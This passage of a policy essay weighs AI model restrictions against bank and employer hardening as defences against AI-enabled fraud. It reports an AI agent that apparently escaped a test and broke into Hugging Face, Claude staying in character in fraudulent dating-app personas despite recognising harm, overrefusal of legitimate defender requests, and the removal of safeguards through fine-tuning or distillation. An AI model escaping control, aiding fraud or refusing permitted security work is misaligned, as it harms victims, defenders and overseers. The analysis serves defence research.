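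Simulations still let researchers find out what a model will do without putting anyone at risk. Squire's study is good evidence that many current models will ask for the money and respond to a buyer's doubts. To learn how often this works on people, researchers would need human participants, as Heiding and Lermen had, and a measure closer to payment than a click.

### The cost to people fighting fraud

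Stricter refusals would stop some criminals but would also hinder people who study and prevent attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in a US competition. The refusal rate, which includes evasive or uselessly vague answers, was 12.2% overall, 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (making computers more secure). Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as other requests.

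The models in that study date from 2024, but a more recent incident shows the problem persists. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* identifies the agent as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

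Fortune (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. In the competition study, models did not refuse any requests to analyse logs. Refusal rates from tests may therefore be poor predictors of refusals in a real attack, when the logs are full of hostile code.

Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, argues that defenders should measure how often models refuse their work and keep a less restricted model in reserve. The advice has merit despite the company's commercial interest. A security team that first discovers during an attack that its model refuses the work will lose time finding another, and many teams lack Hugging Face's experience of running their own models.

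People who work specifically on fraud face the same problem, though there is less evidence about them. A hospital that wants to test its staff needs realistic phishing emails, and a bank may want thousands of scam messages to test a filter. A CSO Online article, reposted on longform.social, reports that security staff run into refusals when building phishing simulations. Heiding and Lermen's study depended on models writing the kind of emails that models are supposed to refuse to write.

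### Verified access for defenders

AI companies have relaxed some safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to tell defence from attack and that restrictions have hindered honest work. Verification gives the company information that the request does not contain, so it can treat identical requests differently depending on who sends them.

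Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. The higher levels are open only to organisations that show they do authorised testing. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and still prohibits extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

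OpenAI runs a similar programme, now called Daybreak, with two levels. Individuals can apply only for the lower level, which keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests refused.

A verified account is valuable to criminals because anyone who takes it over also gets its weaker safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a hardware security key and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication even at its lowest level from 15 December 2026. Both programmes depend on the same sign-in protections that banks need.

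Verification can't guarantee that a real security professional will behave honestly, and it excludes some honest people. Daybreak is not available in every region, and some independent researchers can't or won't provide identity documents. A small business whose payment reminders trigger a refusal is unlikely to apply for verification.

Both programmes are also designed for cybersecurity, which only partly overlaps with fraud prevention. Anthropic has verified Ironscales, an email security company that plans to use its access to create phishing exercises and test its detection systems, according to IT Brief. An academic studying romance scams might not qualify, because that work may not involve computer security. The companies that run the programmes could extend verified access to fraud teams at banks, consumer groups and universities, with the same identity checks and monitoring.

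Teams that already qualify should apply before they need access, because an attack may require a response within minutes, as a phishing attack on Cloudflare did. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest level of access within two days and for the next level within two weeks, though decisions on the next level are currently taking longer.

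## What happens to model restrictions as capable models spread

If one model refuses a fraudster's request, he can try others and keep using whichever helps him most. Tests that average results across many models therefore overstate how well refusals protect his victims.

### The most compliant model

In Squire's simulated furniture scam, buyers paid in advance in 61% of conversations across ten models. With DeepSeek, the most compliant model, they paid in 104 of 120, or 87%. If the developers of the other nine models retrained them to refuse every time, the average would fall to about 9%, because only DeepSeek's 104 payments would remain among the 1,200 conversations. A fraudster who used DeepSeek would still collect in 87% of conversations.

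Retraining DeepSeek as well would barely hinder the fraudster, since buyers paid in 102 of 120 conversations with GLM and 99 with Kimi. Seven of the ten models would have to refuse every time before his best remaining model brought payment in fewer than half of its conversations. He could also choose a model for each victim. With GLM, all buyers paid except some of the guarded ones, and Kimi did best with guarded buyers. Using Kimi for them and GLM for everyone else would have brought payment in 109 of 120 conversations (91%).

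These percentages would not apply to real victims, but any set of models that differ this much would still have a gap between the average and the best option.

The 9% average is the right measure if every fraudster gives up after a refusal, and the 87% is right if they all move to DeepSeek. Suppose fraudsters start out spread evenly across the ten models, nine models refuse, and a share *s* of the fraudsters who meet a refusal switch to DeepSeek. The share of attempts that end in payment is then

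(0.1 + 0.9*s*) × 87%.

| Share of refused fraudsters who switch | Attempts that end in payment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 87% |

If more than about two thirds switched, the payment rate would be higher than the 61% in the original test, because the refusals would have pushed fraudsters towards the most effective model. How much the other nine models' refusals reduce fraud therefore depends on how readily fraudsters switch.

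### What fraudsters use mainstream models for

AI companies publish reports on the criminals they catch. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that were probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One group scripted a WhatsApp chat among half a dozen fake investors and translated it from Chinese in a single block. A victim who joined would see what looked like a lively club of successful traders. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to schedule staff and allocate dormitory places.

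Some groups have automated part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men on social media. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them and sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

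Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and filled them with personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 230 workers, each typing one message a minute for 12 hours a day.

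AI-written text does not seem to have determined which scams succeeded. OpenAI thinks that how a scam reaches its targets matters a great deal, however much AI the scammers use, and that targeted adverts were key to the fake dating agency's scam. If so, losing access to a good model would hurt such a group less than losing its adverts.

These reports cover only criminals the companies caught on their own services. They leave out fraudsters who run downloaded models on their own computers, so nobody can use the reports to work out what share of fraudsters use mainstream models.

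### Do fraudsters switch?

Few of these groups seem to have left because of refusals, but this is only weak evidence that they would stay if refusals became stricter. Most of their requests were for translation and friendly conversation, which models rarely refuse, so they had little reason to leave.

Other kinds of misuse show more clearly what happens after a model refuses. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model declined. According to OpenAI, the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Anthropic found an unauthorised service for biologists that its developers had programmed to use a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Such software can switch models without its users noticing.

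However, there is some evidence that people keep using a restricted model even when they have capable alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda groups that used ChatGPT through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), although they could have used capable Chinese models at home. OpenAI does not know why, but the groups may have found ChatGPT's English better or been used to it.

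Some fraudsters also do not need to switch models themselves. In 2025, according to Anthropic, one criminal ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. If the supplier of such a bot changes models, all his customers change with him. Organised groups would therefore probably switch soon after refusals began to cost them money, while some people working alone would give up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding criminals and propagandists who used several models.

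### What a provider can see across an account

The dating-app case shows why a model cannot catch some frauds by judging one message at a time. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in the conversations showed how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning recognised the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it continued.

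The company that runs the model can also look at everything an account does and what several accounts have in common. Thousands of personas running on similar instructions, a stream of newly created accounts and traffic through known resellers are suspicious together, even if every message is harmless. Reviewing activity this way also helps when a criminal splits a job into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building phishing pages and spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

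Office work can reveal a scam more clearly than the messages sent to victims. Staff at the fake dating agency asked ChatGPT for daily reports listing each target's "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, and one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network whose users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. OpenAI began investigating that network after a tip from WhatsApp, which sees a different part of the same fraud.

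Criminals have ways to obscure this view:

- **Resellers** combine many customers' requests. One relay that Anthropic found carried traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers.
- **Stolen access keys** make a criminal look like the company he stole from. One extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks.
- **Services that retain no data** leave the provider little to examine afterwards. They exist because many honest businesses do not want an AI company to keep their conversations.

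Closing these gaps places some of the burden on honest users. If a provider keeps more conversations and searches them for fraud, most of those conversations will belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

### What bans achieve

OpenAI found that scam centres that lose their accounts very often try to start again, making small changes to avoid detection. New accounts are easy to get. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated sign-up systems that give criminals anonymous access to premium models and exploit free trials, switching accounts when necessary. A group that really took in thousands of dollars a day could buy a new $20 subscription every hour for $480 a day.

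Anthropic's cases outside fraud show that a determined user can return quickly after a ban. The operator of the biologists' service regained access within days. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban also cannot switch off what a user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a mass surveillance system that runs on local models, so closing his account stopped further development but left the system working.

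Bans probably do more good when the provider also shares what it has learned. Apple and Google received details of how the dating apps hid features from app-store reviewers. If they remove the apps, the studio loses its route to new users, which is harder to replace than an AI account. WhatsApp's bans on fake investment groups also forced one Cambodian scam centre to explain to its targets why the groups had disappeared, which it blamed on false complaints by a competitor.

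The amount of money these measures save is unknown. OpenAI could not establish what the Cambodian network's victims had lost before the ban, let alone what others would have lost without it.

### Open-weight models: how far behind, and how safe

How long restrictions on the best hosted models make a difference depends partly on how soon an open-weight model, which no provider can monitor, can do the same work.

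The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, usually trail the leading models by around six months to a year, according to Rescorla (2026) in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He adds that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 are competitive with the leaders on some tasks by some measurements. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at five to 22 months, depending on the task. The two estimates use different measures, so they do not show exactly how much the gap has narrowed.

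Developers can catch up quickly partly through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a covert effort by Alibaba to improve its Qwen models, and says it has caught other Chinese developers doing the same. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it is accusing competitors, but its claim that safeguards do not transfer along with abilities is plausible, because the copying company chooses which answers to train on.

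An open-weight model can come with trained refusals, but Özcan and colleagues explain that anyone with the parameters can train it further on new examples, at little cost, until it stops refusing. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can forbid misuse in the licence, but that is unlikely to deter fraudsters.

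Models without safeguards gave more usable help in the tests by Mai and colleagues described earlier, but a fraudster may not need to remove safeguards to run a simple scam. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, the three most compliant models in Squire's test, ran the furniture scam when given plain instructions, and all three come from model families with open weights.

### Which frauds still need a scarce model

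Writing and translating scam messages no longer requires a leading model. The smallest model Squire is known to have tested was Qwen 3.8 27B. The version she used has 27 billion parameters at one byte each, so it takes up about 27 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. Its simulated buyers paid almost exactly as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, a leading commercial model, and Qwen cost less than half a cent per payment.

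Those conversations usually ended within a few turns, so they don't show that a small model could keep a romance going for three months without contradicting itself. The dating-app studio used Claude for its independent personas and gave a small model from another company the easier job of suggesting three replies for a human worker to choose from. This may mean long conversations still go better with a stronger model, although the studio may have chosen Claude for convenience. A fraudster with a weaker model could make up for some of its weaknesses by having a person check the messages.

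Live video seems harder to automate, though Rescorla reports that existing tools can already produce live imitations of a particular person from limited recordings. The studio hired people to make video calls and follow users on social media because Claude could do neither. It did not need to imitate anyone in particular, so hiring people may just have been cheaper than using such tools.

Long campaigns against companies' computer systems probably depend most on strong models. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Such tokens let a thief into accounts without a password, so criminals could use the same skills for payment fraud. Free software for directing AI agents already exists, so the model is the main thing a criminal has to find.

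None of the misuse that Anthropic reports between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation. Their stronger safeguards may have kept criminals out, or weaker models may have been good enough. If open-weight models continue to lag by the usual amount, they will match the models that criminals did use by the end of 2027.

### Voice-cloning services

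A criminal who wants to imitate a payroll clerk on the phone needs voice-cloning software, which is separate from the language model that might write his script. A company that offers cloning online can ask for the speaker's consent in two main ways. The weaker is a box the customer ticks to declare that the speaker has agreed, which stops only people who are unwilling to lie.

The stronger way is to have the speaker read out a new sentence:

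1. The customer uploads a recording of the voice to be cloned.
2. The service displays a sentence it has just generated.
3. The speaker reads it aloud within a short time.
4. The service compares the two recordings and creates the clone only if the voices match.

A criminal who has only a recording of the clerk's conference talk will fail at the third step. He could pass the check by using another cloning tool to produce the sentence, but then he would already have the clone he wanted. The check therefore protects the clerk only from people who cannot find a cloning tool that lacks such a check.

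Some criminals clearly can find a tool that clones voices without consent. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a deepfake of her daughter claim to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone using a clone of his business partner's voice. Anthropic also found someone using Claude to run a propaganda operation that cloned the voices of three Iranian writers, presumably without their consent.

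Like other AI providers, a voice-cloning service can monitor how customers use it, in addition to checking consent. It processes the text that each clone will speak, so it could notice a customer who clones dozens of unrelated voices and has them all ask for urgent payments. That pattern would be stronger evidence of fraud than any single script, because an actor might legitimately record a scene about a daughter in trouble.

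Services can also watermark their audio with a signal that people cannot hear but software can detect. Rescorla doubts that watermarks offer much protection, since people can remove them and open models need not add them. A bank that detects no watermark therefore still doesn't know whether the caller is real. He sees more promise in confirming that a call comes from the number it displays and, eventually, in identifying callers by name. A fraudster could still explain a call from an unfamiliar number by claiming to have lost their phone.

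### When a restriction buys useful time

Model restrictions no longer do much to prevent ordinary scam messages, because a fraudster can run a good enough model at home. Refusals will still stop people who don't bother to switch to another model, and account monitoring will still catch groups that use hosted services for convenience, but neither is likely to hold back an organised group for long.

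Restrictions can delay even organised groups if the fraud needs an ability that only a few hosted models have. Every company with such a model has to restrict it, because fraudsters would otherwise use the unrestricted one. When the developers of the GLM models tried to copy Fable's skills at breaking into computer systems, Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

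Returning after a ban also has to be expensive. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. A stolen identity costs more than a new email address, though fraudsters can get one more easily than most people can.

The restriction should also be narrow, because the same models help potential victims. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. Blocking live imitation of real people would preserve that help, which withholding a whole model would remove.

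If open-weight models stay six months to a year behind closed ones, a well-enforced restriction can last about that long. That is enough time to prepare one major defence. Japan made phishing-resistant sign-in mandatory for securities firms about six months after the wave of brokerage hijackings in early 2025, and Britain's refund rule took effect ten months after the regulator settled it. A developer that withholds a model because it can impersonate someone convincingly on a video call should therefore warn banks and phone companies as soon as tests show this ability, so they can stop relying on faces and voices to verify identity before a downloadable model can do the same.

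## Dividing effort between the two layers

The time gained by restricting a model is useful only if banks and employers use it for hardening. AI developers pay for most restrictions and banks pay for most hardening, so few organisations can move money directly from one to the other. But regulators decide whether to press developers or banks harder, and every organisation has to decide which of its own measures to pay for first.

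### What a model can know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending the places where criminals use a model's output, made in 2024 on AI Snake Oil, has three steps:

1. A phishing email contains nothing malicious in itself. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link, and the danger lies in the page behind the link.
2. The model that writes the email never sees that page, so it lacks the information it would need to tell phishing from marketing.
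3. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails.

The second step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for a single request but not for a company that monitors whole accounts. They accept this, and consider it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model, partly because an analyst can treat an actual attack as evidence of intent. Their argument is therefore strong against refusals but much weaker against account monitoring and bans.

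The third step depends on how many honest people want the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, because they can't tell whether the person consented and are willing to lose the users who want such images. Refusing to write any emails would turn away too many users. Cloning a particular person's voice is closer to the case of nude images, since most honest users can get the speaker's consent.

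These examples fit Cullen O'Keefe's reply that the right place for a safety measure varies and takes skill and careful thought to find. In May 2024, O'Keefe also argued in *Jural Networks* that wide access to a technology that favours defence can still increase risk. In fraud, this could happen if criminals started using a new model within days while banks took years to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better than the defences they recommended against phishing, which were email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Such a list is unlikely to include a domain registered minutes before the attack, as happened in the Cloudflare case.

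### Three conditions for limiting what AI can do

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) consider limits on an AI capability justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the limits can be targeted. The last condition matters because a limit may reduce honest use more than misuse.

One of their three case studies is automated spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person). The table applies their conditions to three things AI can do for a fraudster. The answers are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections and, for network attacks, on the tests described below.

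| What the AI does | Are other defences insufficient? | Is the potential harm high? | Can developers limit it narrowly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes scam messages | Not for stolen sign-ins, partly for payments | Low per message, high in total | No, because honest users make the same requests |
| Imitates a particular person | Yes, while banks and help desks still trust voices and faces | Yes, as Fideuram's loss suggests | Yes, by checking the person's consent |
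| Breaks into company networks | Yes, until the owners fix their weaknesses | Yes | Partly, because security staff need the same help |

The answers in the first column can change. Once help desks stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity, limits on voice cloning will prevent less fraud, so the burden they place on honest users will be harder to justify.

Anderljung and Hazell also recommend limiting access to the other things criminals need besides AI. Someone who uses AI to design a toxin still needs the chemicals, and a propaganda network needs social media accounts that look real. A fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and closing these "mule" accounts works no matter which AI model or person wrote the messages.

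### Defences for when capable models are everywhere

Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI is getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, a rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals. They acknowledge that limits on only the most advanced models of the day may stay practical for longer.

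They therefore urge more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing what it can do or who has it. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against spear phishing, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), make an email less likely to give a criminal access (defence), and limit what the criminal gains if one does (remedy). A refund is a remedy for the victim, but the criminal still keeps the money, so it reduces fraud only if the bank that pays it responds by improving its checks.

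Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect capable models to stay widely available, and they argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. The second point also counts against hardening, because slow organisational change may hold back defenders more than criminals. A bank may need years to retire its passwords, while a scam group can switch to a new model in an afternoon.

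The premise comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that superintelligent AI could bring much greater changes and that better governance and alignment are urgent. The dispute matters less for fraud than for other risks, because models that run on a desktop computer can already carry out a simple scam.

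Resilience also looks less neglected than it did. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* That cause is very broad, so little of the money may go to replacing passwords.

None of these writers wants to abandon either layer, and combining them is clearly sensible, but some combinations protect better than others. A developer can supplement trained refusals with account monitoring, identity checks and tight security around its model's parameters, which gives it several chances to stop the same fraudster. These safeguards all fail at once if the fraudster downloads another company's model, while a passkey or a payment hold would still work.

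An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that making individual components safer may not reduce the harm people suffer. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system after the storm, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. A model's refusal rate and the number of passkeys each describe a single component, so comparing the two layers requires an estimate of the losses each prevents.

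### A rough calculation

The share of fraud losses that refusals prevent is roughly

*a* × *r* × (1 − *w*),

where *a* is the share of losses from fraud that uses AI, *r* is the share of fraudsters' requests that models refuse, and *w* is the share of refused fraudsters who switch to something else. The share that secure sign-in prevents is roughly

*b* × *c* × *e*,

where *b* is the share of losses that begin with a stolen sign-in, *c* is the share of accounts protected, and *e* is how often the protection works.

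All the inputs in the table are illustrative. The best supported is the 0.25 for *b*, the generous upper limit derived earlier from the FBI's figures.

| Defence | Calculation | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, if half of refused fraudsters switch | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Refusals, if 90% switch | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 4.5% |
| Secure sign-in for 30% of accounts | 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.95 | 7% |
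| Secure sign-in for 90% of accounts | 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 21% |

Which defence prevents more fraud depends on how many accounts have hardened sign-in and how many fraudsters switch after a model refuses them. With 30% of accounts protected, model refusals prevent more fraud unless over 84% of refused fraudsters switch. With 90% protected, hardened sign-in prevents more once slightly over half of them switch.

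The calculation overstates the effect of refusals in two ways. Few models refuse nine in ten requests when the fraud looks like ordinary work, as the furniture scam showed. The formula also assumes that fraudsters who don't switch models give up, but they might write the messages themselves. If only 30% of those who didn't switch gave up, the 22.5% figure would fall to about 7%.

A bank can also overestimate the benefit of secure sign-in if it counts every account with a passkey as protected. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, only 3.6% had no phishable route left. At that level, secure sign-in would prevent less than 1% of losses. In Britain, where account takeover causes about 11% of losses, protecting 90% of accounts would prevent about 9% of losses.

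The gain from a small improvement matters more than the totals when deciding where to put more effort. Raising the refusal rate from 90% to 100% would prevent another 2.5% of losses if half of refused fraudsters switch, but 0.5% if 90% do. Protecting another 10% of accounts would prevent about 2.4% in either case.

Over time, more fraud will probably use AI, so there will be more for refusals to stop, but fraudsters will also find it easier to switch. If AI's share rose from 50% to 90% while switching rose from 50% to 90%, refusals would prevent 8% of losses, down from 22.5%. None of the inputs to the sign-in estimate depends directly on how persuasive the models are.

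Payment checks apply to many of the losses that better sign-in can't prevent. The FBI attributes roughly 60% of losses to investment, tech support, romance and government impersonation scams. If payment checks prevented a fifth of these, they would cut total losses by another 12%. Combined with better sign-in at 90% coverage, they would prevent about a third of all losses. British scam losses fell by about a fifth after the refund rule took effect, though the rule may not have caused all of the fall.

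### When criminals turn to less protected people

Fraudsters can also respond to hardening by targeting different customers. Suppose a bank with a million customers loses £25 million a year to stolen sign-ins, or £25 per customer, and secure sign-in works 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if fraudsters make up half of what they would have stolen from protected customers by stealing more from unprotected ones.

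| | 30% of customers protected | 90% of customers protected |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented without displacement | £7.1 million | £21.4 million |
| Losses prevented if half is displaced | £3.6 million | £10.7 million |
| Average loss per unprotected customer | £30 | £132 |

Total losses fall in every case, but at 90% coverage each unprotected customer loses over five times as much as before. Many of these customers would be people who cannot use a passkey. In reality, displacement would probably be smaller at 90% coverage because criminals would struggle to find enough unprotected people. The bank should still give those customers other protection, such as lower transfer limits.

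How much fraud shifts to unprotected customers when others are protected depends on what limits the criminals. A gang that emails every customer is already attacking the unprotected ones, so it can't shift to them. A gang with ten callers can make only so many calls, so it will call people whose accounts it can get into. If AI made the calls, the gang could phone everyone, and protecting some customers would no longer raise the risk for the rest, because that risk would already be high.

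Criminals may also move between banks. The first bank to harden its sign-in will lose less to fraud, even if a slower competitor's losses rise by the same amount. A shared deadline avoids this shift in losses, which is a good argument for a mandate even in a country whose largest banks are already improving.

### Delay, exclusion and weak incentives

A developer can retrain a model for all its users at once, but customers have to set up passkeys one by one, and even the companies in the FIDO Alliance's index had enrolled only about a third of accounts. The calculation supports this objection for the early stages of a rollout, when refusals may well prevent more fraud. But a bank can hold risky payments, limit what recovered accounts can do, and stop accepting a voice as proof of identity without waiting for customers to set up passkeys, so it should do these first.

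Hardening also puts much of the burden on people who did nothing to cause the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers should bear some of it, since they profit from AI's beneficial uses, but see no legal tool to make them. Customers currently face delays and lockouts, and have to pay for new devices. A bank that saves £1 million in fraud by locking out thousands of honest customers may not have reduced the total harm, so it should count lockouts as well as fraud losses.

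Many organisations have had little reason to spend enough on security. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses. A company that postpones an upgrade keeps all the savings, while its customers or suppliers may bear much of the loss. Refund rules can correct this for banks, as Britain's experience suggests, but they don't apply to an employer with an old payroll system.

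Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can for a test, because it might discover a danger that it can't prevent and then have to admit it. They want outsiders to run such tests and use them mainly as early warnings, so that others can prepare.

### AI that attacks the software

Passkeys and payment checks depend on the security of the software behind them. A criminal who breaks into an employer's payroll system can change the bank accounts that salaries are paid into without deceiving a clerk or a help desk. If AI makes such break-ins easy, hardening the sign-in page will prevent less fraud than calculated.

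The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier test networks, but it left none in this one and made its security stronger. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

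A typical successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

At that price, attacking a company's payroll could be very profitable, but attacking bank customers one by one would not be, since the average loss per case of unauthorised fraud in Britain is about £210. Customers are in greater danger from an attack on a system that thousands of them share.

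Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

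Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group, so AI can't yet break into everything, but the improvement between the two models is large.

Criminals' use of AI is less advanced but increasing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency says these attacks cost less largely because attackers can combine freely available attack software with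 "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

If most attacks use known weaknesses, hardening is still the answer, but it needs to cover more of the organisation's software and happen faster. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). AI can help because it also finds faults for the people who fix them. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

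After a bank finds a fault, it still has to test the fix before installing it on a live payment system, whereas a criminal loses little if an attack crashes. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks are likely to grow faster than automated defences.

This makes restrictions on AI hacking more valuable than restrictions on scam messages. Few models have shown this level of ability, and a successful attack can harm thousands of people. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its limits on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A persistent attacker could still exploit the remaining 8.5%, but he would have to keep trying on a service where OpenAI can detect him and close his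 account.

If open-weight models remain six months to a year behind, criminals could get a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between May and November 2027. Banks and employers should use that time to make sure an intruder on their network can't move money alone. For example, a separate system could refuse any large payment unless an employee has signed its amount and destination with a hardware key. The intruder would then have to break into that system too, or deceive the employee.

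### A decision procedure

#### For a bank

1. Divide last year's losses into those that began with stolen access and those that customers paid willingly. For cases that are hard to classify, ask whether the criminal could have succeeded without getting into the account.
2. Make the changes that need nothing from customers, starting with account recovery and the largest unusual payments.
3. Estimate how much each further measure would save per pound spent, using the bank's own losses. With losses like the British average, where authorised scams cost far more than account takeover, payment checks would probably come first. A Japanese broker recovering from the 2025 hijackings would start with sign-in.
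4. Replace phishable sign-in in stages, and find other ways to protect the customers who can't switch.
5. After six months, check whether total losses have fallen or have moved to unprotected customers or other kinds of payment. If they have moved, extend the protection before making it stricter for people who already have it.

The bank can't control which models criminals use, so it should plan as though they have a capable one. It can still help AI developers by reporting scams that seem to rely on their services.

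#### For an employer

An employer should first list everyone who can send payments, change salary account numbers or reset other people's access. Even a large company may have only a dozen such people, so it can give them all hardware keys and a strict account recovery process within weeks.

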